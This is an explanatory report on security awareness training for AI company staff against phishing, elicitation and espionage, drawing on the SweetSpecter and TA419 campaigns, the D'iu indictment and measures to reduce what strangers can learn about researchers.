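# Security awareness training against social engineering of AI staff

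## What the training defends against and what it consists of

Security awareness training teaches staff to recognise and report attempts to deceive or manipulate them. Companies that develop advanced AI systems provide it because rival firms and foreign intelligence services want their employees' access to the models and the code behind them, and their knowledge of how to build the next ones. The main threat is social engineering, in which an attacker deceives or manipulates a person into giving up access or information. The attacker then needs no flaw in the software, because an employee with legitimate access provides what the attacker wants.

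The most familiar form of social engineering is phishing, a deceptive message meant to obtain passwords or other credentials, run malicious software or prompt some other harmful action. Spear phishing targets one person or a small group, using facts about them. Some forms need no malicious message. Elicitation draws out information through ordinary-seeming conversation, without openly asking for it, and a honeypot is a romantic or sexual approach made to gain access, information or leverage. The attacker always needs a lure (the message or offer that draws the target in) and usually a pretext, a false identity and story that make the approach seem legitimate.

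An open bribe involves no deception, so strictly speaking it isn't social engineering. Companies tend to cover it in the same training anyway, because a bribe often follows a friendship that began under a pretext, and because employees should respond to both in the same way, by telling the security team.

### How an attack unfolds

An approach rarely begins with a request for company secrets, according to Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whose advice appears in the Fortune article *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). It may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The request comes later, and it works because of the stages before it.

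Dana, an invented researcher, can read the weights of an unreleased model. Weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. An attacker picks Dana as a target from a paper's author list and a public profile that mentions her team. Posing as the organiser of an academic workshop, the attacker emails her an invitation to review submissions. To build trust, the attacker spends three weeks exchanging friendly messages with her about real papers and asks for nothing. The attacker then asks her to sign in to the review site with her work account. The site is fake, and when she signs in, the attacker gains control of her signed-in session. The attacker uses it to read internal documents under Dana's name, find out where the weights are stored, and write to one of her colleagues, as Dana, to ask for wider permissions.

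Dana cannot tell that an attacker has chosen her, and the first email looks like a dozen others she gets each month. While the attacker builds trust, she may notice some of the signs O'Neill lists, which include a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. The list comes from one practitioner's experience with executives, but nothing on it is specific to them. Dana first has something definite to verify when the request arrives. She can make a second-channel check, which means confirming the request through a separate route that the sender did not supply, such as writing to the workshop's chair at the address on the chair's university page. Even after she has signed in, a quick call to the security team may stop the attacker before he steals the weights.

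Real attacks often skip stages. A bulk phishing message combines the approach and the request in a few lines. In elicitation, the target may never notice a request, only a pleasant conversation with someone curious.

### What attackers want from AI staff

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard account of the threat to weights. RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, based it largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Its reasons for worrying about weights first were partly economic. Training had cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending and of the data and research that went into training. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

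The size of model weights helps the defender, because a frontier model's files run to terabytes and a company can watch for copying on that scale or block it. RAND also pointed out that most uses of weights do not require free access to the full files, so a company can limit that access to a few people. The model's architecture is harder to protect because it is far smaller, many more people need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". RAND set that problem aside in 2024.

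In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same framework to the unpublished techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in the researchers' workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief still needs computing power, data and engineers to exploit it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated.

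This is the main reason why staff without access to weights are worth approaching. An engineer who makes models run faster may never open the weight files and still know several things that a competitor would pay for. Other employees have other things to offer:

- credentials, because even a junior employee's account lets an attacker read internal documents and write to senior colleagues from a trusted address
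- plans, such as release dates, chip purchases or who is about to leave
- introductions, which an assistant, a recruiter or a friend on another team can make without knowing any secrets at all

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also counted former employees as a separate route, since people keep what they know after they leave.

The 2024 RAND report lists 38 distinct attack routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs. The 2026 study lists 44. The six new routes are poisoned training data, elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which routes were feasible for attackers of differing strength. The experts judged social engineering feasible even for the weakest class,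 roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. They consistently treated human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and elicitation, as the highest-priority threat. These are informed opinions about what could happen. They do not measure how often a company's staff face such approaches, and published counts for AI firms are very scarce.

### The parts of a programme and its aims

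A typical programme starts with an annual course, usually online and often compulsory, on common tricks and the company's rules. Many employers also send their staff harmless simulated phishing messages to test or train them. Someone who falls for one may land on a page explaining which signs they missed. This instruction at the moment of the mistake is called embedded training. Staff whose work or position makes them more likely targets (researchers with access to weights, executives and their assistants, recruiters, people about to travel) may get briefings in person. The programme also includes a reporting channel, such as a button in the email program, a chat channel or a phone number staffed at night.

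These programmes have several aims, one of which is to reduce the number of people who are deceived. Employers usually track this by the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a phishing message. Trials of courses and simulations, mostly at hospitals, universities and ordinary firms, have tended to find small effects on the click rate.

A lower click rate also gives limited protection against a message sent to many people. Suppose an attacker sends one lure to 200 employees, and each has a 5% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If training cut the click rate to 1%, which would be an excellent result, there would still be about an 87% chance that somebody clicks. For a spear-phishing message sent to a single researcher, the same training would cut the risk fivefold.

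Faster reporting is a separate aim, and it may be the more valuable one against bulk attacks. If one recipient in 200 reports the message within a few minutes, the security team can delete it from the other inboxes and block the fake site. The usual measure is the report rate, the share of recipients who report the message, but the time until the first report arguably matters more. Reports are also almost the only way a company learns of an approach that left no trace on its systems, such as a stranger asking odd questions at a dinner.

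Another aim is to limit the damage when someone is deceived. Most of this is engineering: sign-in methods that a fake page cannot capture, accounts that open only what their owner needs, and approval by several people for the most sensitive actions. Training plays a smaller part. If Dana were fooled, a colleague who had learned to phone her before granting wider permissions would still stop the attack. An employer that judges its programme by click rate alone would not notice that the colleague had stopped it.

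### What companies and the US government did in 2026

Much of the public information about training at AI companies comes from newspaper reports in late 2026. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's training in October. According to onvista's *Presse* (2026), which carried the German agency dpa-AFX's account of that article, OpenAI warns employees that outsiders may offer them money for trade secrets and may eavesdrop on them in cafés. Some sessions cover honeypots. The company recommends that staff not display its logo in public and that they leave nothing on whiteboards, even inside the office, in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarizes the same reporting, lists privacy screens on public transport as another precaution at leading labs.

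According to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which carried a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, the New York Times reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all given staff similar advice during the year. The reported advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

Much of this advice fits the RAND analysis well. Hiding company logos makes employees harder to pick out of a crowd. Clean whiteboards, privacy screens and quiet voices in cafés help protect unpublished methods, which can leak through a glance or an overheard remark, but do little to protect model weights, which can't be stolen that way. These habits also take little effort. Avoiding strangers at industry events is harder, and staff are likely to ignore that advice because researchers attend largely to meet people they do not know. The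 newspaper accounts show what the companies told their staff, but whether the advice changed anyone's behaviour is unknown.

The Journal's article came days after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried. The allegation concerns an insider's own act, not social engineering. Companies address insider risk mostly with access controls and monitoring. The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, and that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in staff activity and document access. Both measures should also help when an outsider is using a deceived employee's account.

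The companies have been hiring people who know this work from government. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles (work against foreign spying) by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Revelio Labs workforce data compiled by Reuters and reported by Ma. OpenAI went from nine to 22, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The upward trend is clear enough, though some of it may reflect how fast these companies are growing, and the job category is presumably a loose one.

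*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November report in the Financial Times that gave more detail. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and it separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is firmer evidence. In it, the company told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

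Government help has been patchier. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. One paragraph gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting personnel, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. The list does not include staff training. Help with vetting could still matter a good deal, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included government-standard vetting among the measures needed against the most capable states, and thought that companies might be unable to implement some of those measures without government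 support. Threat intelligence is the useful item for someone writing a staff briefing, because it covers what foreign services are currently trying and on whom.

Over roughly the same period, the administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments to fight technology theft. The strike force had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Prokerala attributes the account of the disbanding to six people who spoke to the New York Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken a series of enforcement and counterintelligence actions. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives described the help as often one-sided in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If that is common,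 a company will learn about approaches to its employees mainly from the employees themselves, and only if they report them.

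## Learning from past campaigns against AI companies and AI experts

Public reports describe two espionage campaigns against people who work on AI in enough detail to reconstruct them. In May 2024, attackers sent OpenAI employees malware disguised as a customer's problem. In 2026, a different group targeted AI policy experts outside AI companies, once by posing as a senior Anthropic employee. Researchers connect both groups to China, though the published evidence is circumstantial.

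### The malware emails of May 2024

The sender claimed to be a ChatGPT user who needed support, and attached a compressed file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside it would have displayed a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages, and also installed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the infected computer). SugarGh0st can record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. A victim would have had little reason for suspicion, because the attachment contained what the sender had promised.

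The email security company Proofpoint and OpenAI both described these emails, and their accounts almost certainly concern the same campaign. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, published in May 2024, reported fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter*, published in October 2024, described emails to a small number of OpenAI staff. Both accounts give the same month for the emails, the same malware and the same attachment name. The group's name also matches, as Proofpoint had provisionally labelled it UNK_SweetSpecter, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

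In May an outside "credible source" warned OpenAI that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI contacted the people it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. It is less clear what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses. OpenAI concludes that its security mechanisms blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", but its specific finding covers only corporate email, and an employer's filters do not normally cover private accounts.

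The public learned on 9 October 2024, five months after the emails, that OpenAI was the target (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). Other companies could use the technical details in Proofpoint's brief to look for the malware well before then, but their staff could not have known from the brief whose employees the attackers had chosen.

Proofpoint was cautious about who was responsible. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use, and Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, had found signs of Chinese-language operators in earlier SugarGh0st campaigns. Proofpoint confirmed those language traces but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. Language traces provide very little evidence of who employs the attackers.

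Proofpoint inferred the campaign's purpose mostly from the emails. The sender wrote to very few people, showed interest in a particular piece of software, and wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to obtain non-public information about generative AI. It also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May on US plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The timing is weak evidence of the purpose, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files on the same day. The report is therefore unlikely to have prompted the emails, though the policy behind it might have.

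Because the attacker asked for technical contacts, a support or communications employee would have been a worthwhile target even without access to secrets. One forwarded email could have introduced the attacker to an engineer. Support staff also open strangers' attachments as part of their job, so telling them not to open unexpected attachments is useless. They need a safe place to open these files, such as an isolated machine.

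SweetSpecter probably had other pretexts. OpenAI found that users of ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure had asked for variations on a job recruitment message and for attachment names that filters would not block. Cisco Talos found other decoys in SugarGh0st campaigns, including a conference registration form and a research paper abstract, either of which would look ordinary in a researcher's inbox.

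### TA419 and the invented committee

On 1 October 2026, Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) first publicly described a group that Proofpoint calls TA419. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), the group had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal sign-in details from people at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms. Proofpoint regards the group's interest in AI as an extension of an older interest in defence, energy and foreign policy.

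In February 2026, TA419 impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was then the subject of heated public debate. An analyst in that field would probably have had opinions on it and been pleased that Anthropic seemed to want them.

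The larger campaign began on 8 July. TA419 first posed as Lynne Parker, who had helped to lead the White House's science and technology policy office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, who also works on foreign policy. The emails invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains. Markovic and Mascellino describe what happened next:

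1. The first email contained no malicious link and did not ask for a password. It only invited a reply.
2. If the target replied, TA419 sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. Shortening a link hides its destination.
3. The link led to a site that checked whether the visitor was human, behind what looked like a loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. A check like this can also keep out the automated scanners that look for phishing pages.
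4. The visitor then saw a copy of a OneDrive folder containing documents. Clicking on one opened what appeared to be a separate Chrome window with a Microsoft sign-in form. In fact the phishing page had drawn the whole window.
5. The page relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft, so the sign-in succeeded even with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password. The attackers could then take the session cookie, the token that keeps a browser signed in. Their software also accepted the "Keep me signed in" prompt, to make the stolen session last longer.

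Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that the opening messages appeared designed to start a conversation and build trust. The link came only after the target had, in a sense, asked for it. Dana's case followed the same order, which defeats the most common phishing advice, to check emails for suspicious links. A recipient who checks the first email will find none, and may then trust the sender more.

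Proofpoint did not name the targets, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Engler received an email that seemed to come from Parker and invited him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off". He checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor.

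Engler's suspicion was too vague to be much use by itself. He did not mention a misspelt address or an odd phrase to Reuters, and plenty of genuine emails feel slightly off. Asking other people in the field mattered more, because they could tell him something he could not learn from the email. This was easier for him than it would be for many employees, because AI policy is a small field and a former White House official knows whom to ask. A researcher six months into a first job might feel just as uneasy about an email from a famous professor but not know whom to ask, and would probably be embarrassed to raise it. The security team has to give such employees someone to ask and make them comfortable asking.

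Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious messages in her name in early July. The recent campaign involved fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, who worked on subjects such as AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint took this as a sign of interest in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology. Otto points out that the report neither identified victims nor said whether TA419 got into any accounts.

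Proofpoint attributed the emails to a China-aligned group because of the malware, the internet infrastructure behind the attacks and the choice of targets, which fits China's intelligence priorities. Shared tools and infrastructure are decent evidence that one group ran several campaigns, but weaker evidence of who pays the group. The choice of targets can't settle who pays it either, since many governments would like to know the US government's plans for chip exports. The report did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government, which has long denied conducting cyberespionage.

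TA415, a separate China-aligned group, used the same method as TA419. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in July and August 2025 the group posed as the chair of the House select committee on competition with China. Its targets were mostly specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations, who would want to answer a message from someone so important in their field.

### Employees, outside experts and the public

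News reports on phishing and AI often use similar headlines for three different groups of people. A trainer who doesn't separate these groups will misjudge the threats employees face.

SweetSpecter's campaign is the clearest documented case of attackers writing to an AI company's employees, and it involved fewer than ten people. In 2023 and 2024, scammers hijacked the personal X accounts of several OpenAI staff, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, to advertise a fake cryptocurrency. It is not publicly known how they got in, though phishing is one possibility. The scammers evidently wanted money, but a spy who controlled the same accounts could have sent private messages to colleagues, who would have had little reason to doubt them.

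TA419's known targets were outside experts. Headlines about the campaign mentioned Anthropic because the attackers impersonated an Anthropic employee, but no published account describes an email to staff at an AI company. The case still matters to these companies. Their policy teams work on the same subjects as the experts, attend the same meetings and would plausibly receive the same invitation. An expert's mailbox may also contain years of correspondence with people at AI companies. An attacker who took it over could reply within an existing thread from the expert's real address, and the recipient would see nothing wrong with the sender.

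The remaining group is the public, whom criminals lure with the names of popular AI products. Microsoft covered this practice in June 2026. It works because so many people want the products. These scams justify a warning to customers, and employees can fall for a fake download too. But an increase in such scams does not show that spies are taking more interest in a company's staff, and a security team that counted them as attacks on the company would greatly exaggerate the threat to its researchers.

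### How much the record leaves out

Both of the detailed cases depend heavily on Proofpoint, which sells email protection and security awareness training. Other security firms can check its technical findings against the indicators it publishes, so its commercial interest is no reason to doubt them. But its line of business does affect which attacks become known. Proofpoint sees emails, mostly its customers', and chooses which findings to publish. It will not see a phone call, a chat on a private messaging app or a conversation in a bar. If nearly all the documented cases are phishing, that is partly because an email security company documented them.

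The number of news stories is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Markovic, Mascellino and Otto all summarise the same Proofpoint report on TA419. Reuters added independent evidence by finding Engler and interviewing Parker. This confirmed that the emails existed and that Parker had not sent them, but neither Engler nor Parker could confirm who had.

AI companies themselves disclose little. OpenAI's account of SweetSpecter was unusually open, but it described an attack that the company says it stopped. A company that had lost something would have to consider lawyers, investors and perhaps an active investigation before publishing anything. Successful espionage is also harder to notice than fraud. The scammers who took over the X accounts revealed themselves as soon as they posted, but an attacker who uses a stolen session cookie to read somebody's email has every reason to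 avoid notice, and the victim may never find out.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such attacks work. Suppose that TA419 wrote to nine people in July and that all nine resisted, which is more than anyone has reported. The attack could still be dangerous, because one that fools 28% of its targets would fail against all nine about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The cases are much better evidence of how attackers operate, and trainers should use them for that purpose.

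### What to put in the training

The known pretexts were a customer's problem, a company's request for feedback, an invitation to join a committee and an invitation to contribute to a Senate report. In each case, the attacker asked for help with something the target was good at. Phishing courses often tell staff to look out for threats, prizes and artificial urgency, but the published descriptions of these emails suggest none of these. A course for AI staff should include at least one example that is courteous, well informed and not urgent, because an approach to a researcher or a policy analyst is likely to look like that.

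Training should also teach staff when to check a contact's identity. Mascellino quotes Proofpoint's advice that people TA419 might target should treat unsolicited outreach on their subject as a "plausible pretext stage" and verify it through an independent channel. Taken literally, this is a lot to ask of people whose work depends on hearing from strangers. A less demanding rule would allow a friendly reply, but require employees to confirm the sender's identity through a second channel before they first open a link or file from the sender or sign in at the sender's request. A researcher who gets a dozen unsolicited invitations a month and pursues four of them would have at most four checks to make, at a few minutes each. The rule would have interrupted TA419 at its second email. It does not protect against an attacker who only wants to talk, since a reply can itself reveal useful information.

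In the exercise that goes with the rule, an instructor can show staff an invitation similar to Engler's email, ask what they would do next, and accept only answers that involve contacting somebody by another route. Engler's email is a good model because no flaw in it has been published. The exercise should not be a hunt for mistakes, because staff who learn to look for errors may conclude that an email without errors is safe. They may also learn to rely on nationality, which would not have helped here because TA419 used the names of Parker and Crebo-Rediker, both well-known Americans.

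Employees need to know that the security team wants to hear about strange messages to their personal email and social media accounts. SweetSpecter wrote to personal addresses, which the company could not see into, and OpenAI found out because an outsider told it. Even if only a few employees receive a message, one of them may well report it. If nine employees of one company receive the same message and each has a 15% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 77%. TA419's targets worked for several organisations, so a report to one employer would not have reached the rest unless somebody passed it on. Security teams at AI companies would benefit from having contacts at the think tanks and universities that their policy staff deal with.

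Case reports are published too late to warn staff about particular emails. Proofpoint's report on TA419 appeared twelve weeks after the July campaign began and roughly eight months after the Anthropic impersonation. By then the attackers could have switched to another name and another controversy. A short bulletin when a new campaign becomes public is still worthwhile because it prompts people to check their inboxes, and some may find that they replied. The annual course should concentrate on the sequence of harmless contact, reply and then sign-in, which is likely to stay the same when the names and controversies change.

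Senior staff also need to know that attackers may impersonate them. The think-tank analyst who received the February email could have exposed it by asking the real Anthropic employee, but only by using contact details from outside the email. Companies can make this easier by publishing an address or phone number where outsiders can ask whether a message is genuine. An employee who is thanked for an email they never sent should report it the same day, because other people have probably received one too.

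## Finding and reducing what strangers can learn about staff

To send a well-informed invitation, an attacker must first work out who is worth inviting and what would interest that person. For AI researchers, he can do most of this from public sources. Researchers and their employers published much of the material themselves, usually for good reasons, and only some of it is easy to take down.

### An exposure review of one researcher

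In an exposure review, a member of the security team searches for an employee as a stranger would, without using company systems, and then goes through the results with the employee. A couple of hours should be enough, since an attacker with many potential targets is unlikely to spend longer on each. A review of Dana, the hypothetical researcher who can read the weights of an unreleased model, might find the following.

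| Source | What it reveals about Dana | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Author list of a paper | Her employer, her field and her closest collaborators | Plan for it |
| Acknowledgements and contributor list in a model's technical report | That she helps to run the model, so she can probably reach its weights | Ask for a broader heading next time |
| Public code repository | A personal email address, and the time zone she was working in | Switch to a no-reply address; old copies will remain |
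| Professional profile | Her team, her start date, past employers and contacts | Remove the team name and hide the contacts |
| Conference programme | The room she will be in at 2 pm on a Tuesday | Plan for it |
| Press list of sought-after researchers | That rivals want to hire her | Plan for it |
| Data broker | Her home address, phone number and relatives | Have it removed, and check again later |

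Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, attaches the author's name, email address and time zone to every change. Data brokers compile personal details from property records, marketing lists and other sources, and sell them to almost anyone.

The contributor list is probably the most useful to a spy, because it links names to kinds of access. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 grouped contributors by task, including those who monitored the training run. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom can read the weights. An attacker who picked employees at random would find one of the 40 about once in 50 tries. If contributor lists and profiles led him to 80 people on the relevant teams, 32 of whom had access, two in five of the people he picked from that group would have access.

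The other sources help him plan the approach. He can write to Dana about her paper and impersonate a former colleague he found through her profile. The repository gives him an email address that her employer's filters do not cover, and the conference programme shows where he could meet her. Removing one or two of these items would not stop him. The automated profiling tool in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) typically stopped searching after two to five sources because it had enough information.

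Dana should assume that any stranger knows the items she can only plan for. Someone who mentions her co-authors and asks about Tuesday's talk could have found both with a search engine. For the same reason, the company's help desk should never accept a start date or a manager's name as proof of identity. The reviewer should delete the finished file once Dana has acted on it, because an attacker who obtained it would not have to do the research.

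### The case against Igor D'iu

US prosecutors allege that Russian handlers gave an agent files of this kind on employees of a Silicon Valley company. A federal grand jury has indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, for conspiring to act as a foreign government's agent, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and identity-document fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, cites court papers in *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026) and reports that D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November and remains in custody, with the next hearing due on 17 December. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

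The government's account rests largely on an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026). Wong wrote it to obtain an arrest warrant and included only what he thought necessary to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. He alleges that D'iu entered the country unlawfully in June or July 2026 and received "taskings and significant resources" to research and stalk the company's employees. The documents do not name the company. *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (Meduza, 2026) notes that Reuters and BBC News Russian identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software the Pentagon and Ukraine use.

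Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, describes court papers alleging that the handlers supplied "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive, which covered their relatives, careers, home addresses, and strengths and weaknesses. The handlers also allegedly told D'iu to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. Investigators say that all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees, and that D'iu had searched Google for other employees' addresses.

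The FBI says it also recovered a notebook with ten handwritten addresses. At least five matched employees' homes, according to h.ua's *США висунули чотири обвинувачення росіянину Ігорю Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (2026). An opinion piece, *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), says all ten were employees' addresses, but trainers who use the case should say "at least five".

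The Justice Department released photographs that it says D'iu took of laptop screens on outdoor tables at two cafés near Palantir's Palo Alto offices. Prosecutors also allege that he carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to collect data from any employees in range. Martin points out that the filings do not show whether this yielded anything. RIA Novosti relays a Bloomberg report that no confidential Palantir information leaked.

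The investigation began because an employee noticed a car behind her. On 3 September D'iu allegedly followed her for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco. According to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026), she tried to lose him on back roads and in a grocery store car park, then called 911 and was told to drive to a police station. The driver gave up after she reached an officer. Police say D'iu told them he wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir then provided security footage showing his rented car outside the office on earlier days.

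If the allegations are true, the handlers did not fully trust the addresses they had, since they sent someone to knock on doors. Brokers' records are often out of date, so removing a correct entry would make an attacker check more wrong ones. But much of the alleged surveillance needed no online information. Anyone can sit in the café nearest an office or follow a car out of its car park. Staff can protect themselves against this by keeping work off screens strangers can see, and by driving to a police station instead of home if a car seems to be following them.

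The case is weaker evidence about the risk at AI developers. The alleged motive was Palantir's help to Ukraine, and prosecutors describe harassment as well as intelligence gathering. They have not described any attempt to befriend or recruit the employees, though a list of someone's weaknesses would help with that.

### Whether exposure makes someone a target

No study appears to have measured whether researchers who reduce the public information about themselves receive fewer approaches from attackers. The nearest evidence is about how attackers choose their targets.

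Between August 2013 and July 2014, one group sent 647 fake job applications to 274 people at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. The attached CVs apparently belonged to real scientists who knew nothing about it, and many of the emails contained a one-pixel image with a malicious link. Kotson and Schulz (2015), in *Characterizing Phishing Threats with Natural Language Processing*, found that every recipient was a researcher or a group leader, and none were secretaries, IT staff or members of the security team. The group had either looked people up or obtained a list of technical staff only.

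Kotson and Schulz then tested whether the attackers had matched CVs to recipients. They scored the overlap in wording between CVs and recipients' LinkedIn profiles from 0 to 1, giving more weight to rare terms. The median score was 0.00665 for the pairs that the attackers had chosen, about a third higher than the median of 0.00503 for all possible pairs. Chance alone would produce distributions this far apart less than once in 10,000 times.

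The attackers therefore probably knew what their targets worked on. They could have learned this from papers and staff pages, which contain much the same facts as LinkedIn. The comparison also covered only the 100 of 274 recipients whose LinkedIn pages the researchers could use. The other 174 received the emails anyway. Without data on the staff whom the attackers did not target, nobody can tell whether a thin profile lowered the risk. An earlier study by Dewan and colleagues, which Kotson and Schulz discuss, found that LinkedIn data did not help to distinguish targeted emails from others, but it counted the words in the profiles without analysing their meaning.

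*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, a much larger study of ordinary crime by Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, analysed more than 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users. People whose details had leaked in an earlier data breach were among those at higher risk, according to CyberScoop's *42% of Gmail scams targeted American users, Google finds*. This links exposure to being targeted, but criminals who buy leaked address lists choose their victims very differently from a spy who wants one laboratory's methods.

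*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, reports that people who share private information recklessly online are more susceptible to phishing. Research of this kind doesn't show whether removing that information would protect them. Carelessness may cause both the sharing and the susceptibility, in which case tidying their profiles would not make them harder to fool.

The case for reducing exposure therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what attackers need. This reasoning justifies cheap measures but is a poor basis for expensive ones.

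### Comparing the measures

Removing home addresses from data brokers' records is probably the best value. An employer can pay a removal service for each employee, or staff can send the requests themselves. California's Delete Act lets residents send one request to all registered data brokers, though it does not cover public records such as property deeds. Someone has to repeat the searches because brokers buy new data. The searches should also cover other people in the household, whose records may reveal the same address. Removal makes stalking and unwanted visits harder, though it does nothing against phishing emails. The visitors could include angry members of the public, whom a well-known researcher may have more reason to fear than spies.

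Vaguer job titles cost no money, but they protect the individual more than the company. Suppose a random half of the 80 people on the attacker's list remove their team names and he can no longer find them. About 16 of the remaining 40 have access, so two in five of his picks are still right, and he may need only one. Vaguer titles protect the company only if nearly everyone on a team adopts them, along with the people who write its contributor lists. If only the people with access to weights have vague profiles, an attacker will be able to identify them by their vague profiles.

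Closing a public staff directory is easy, and few people will miss it. The internal directory matters more, because an attacker who takes over one account can use the directory to find the next target, as Dana's attacker did. But employees need it to find a colleague's real phone number for second-channel checks. A sensible compromise is to let staff look up one person at a time, block bulk downloads, and hide who belongs to the groups with access to weights. This takes some engineering work and will occasionally slow down someone who needs to know whom to ask.

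Some companies also separate people physically. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. This limits what colleagues can see and overhear, but it may also help someone watching from the street work out whom to follow.

Extra protection for the most exposed people costs the most per person. It might include an in-person briefing, help with home security, stronger sign-in methods and a named member of the security team to call at any hour. A company can afford this because it needs to cover only the few dozen people who have both valuable access and a public reputation. These measures are likely to protect them better than hiding information about them would, since most still work when the attacker already knows who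 they are.

### What secrecy would cost

Researchers use named authorship to show what they have done, so a company that withheld it would struggle to hire people who expect to change jobs or return to a university. Junior staff would lose the most, because a single line in a contributor list may be the only public proof of important work for an engineer two years into a career. Companies also recruit by showing candidates who they would work with.

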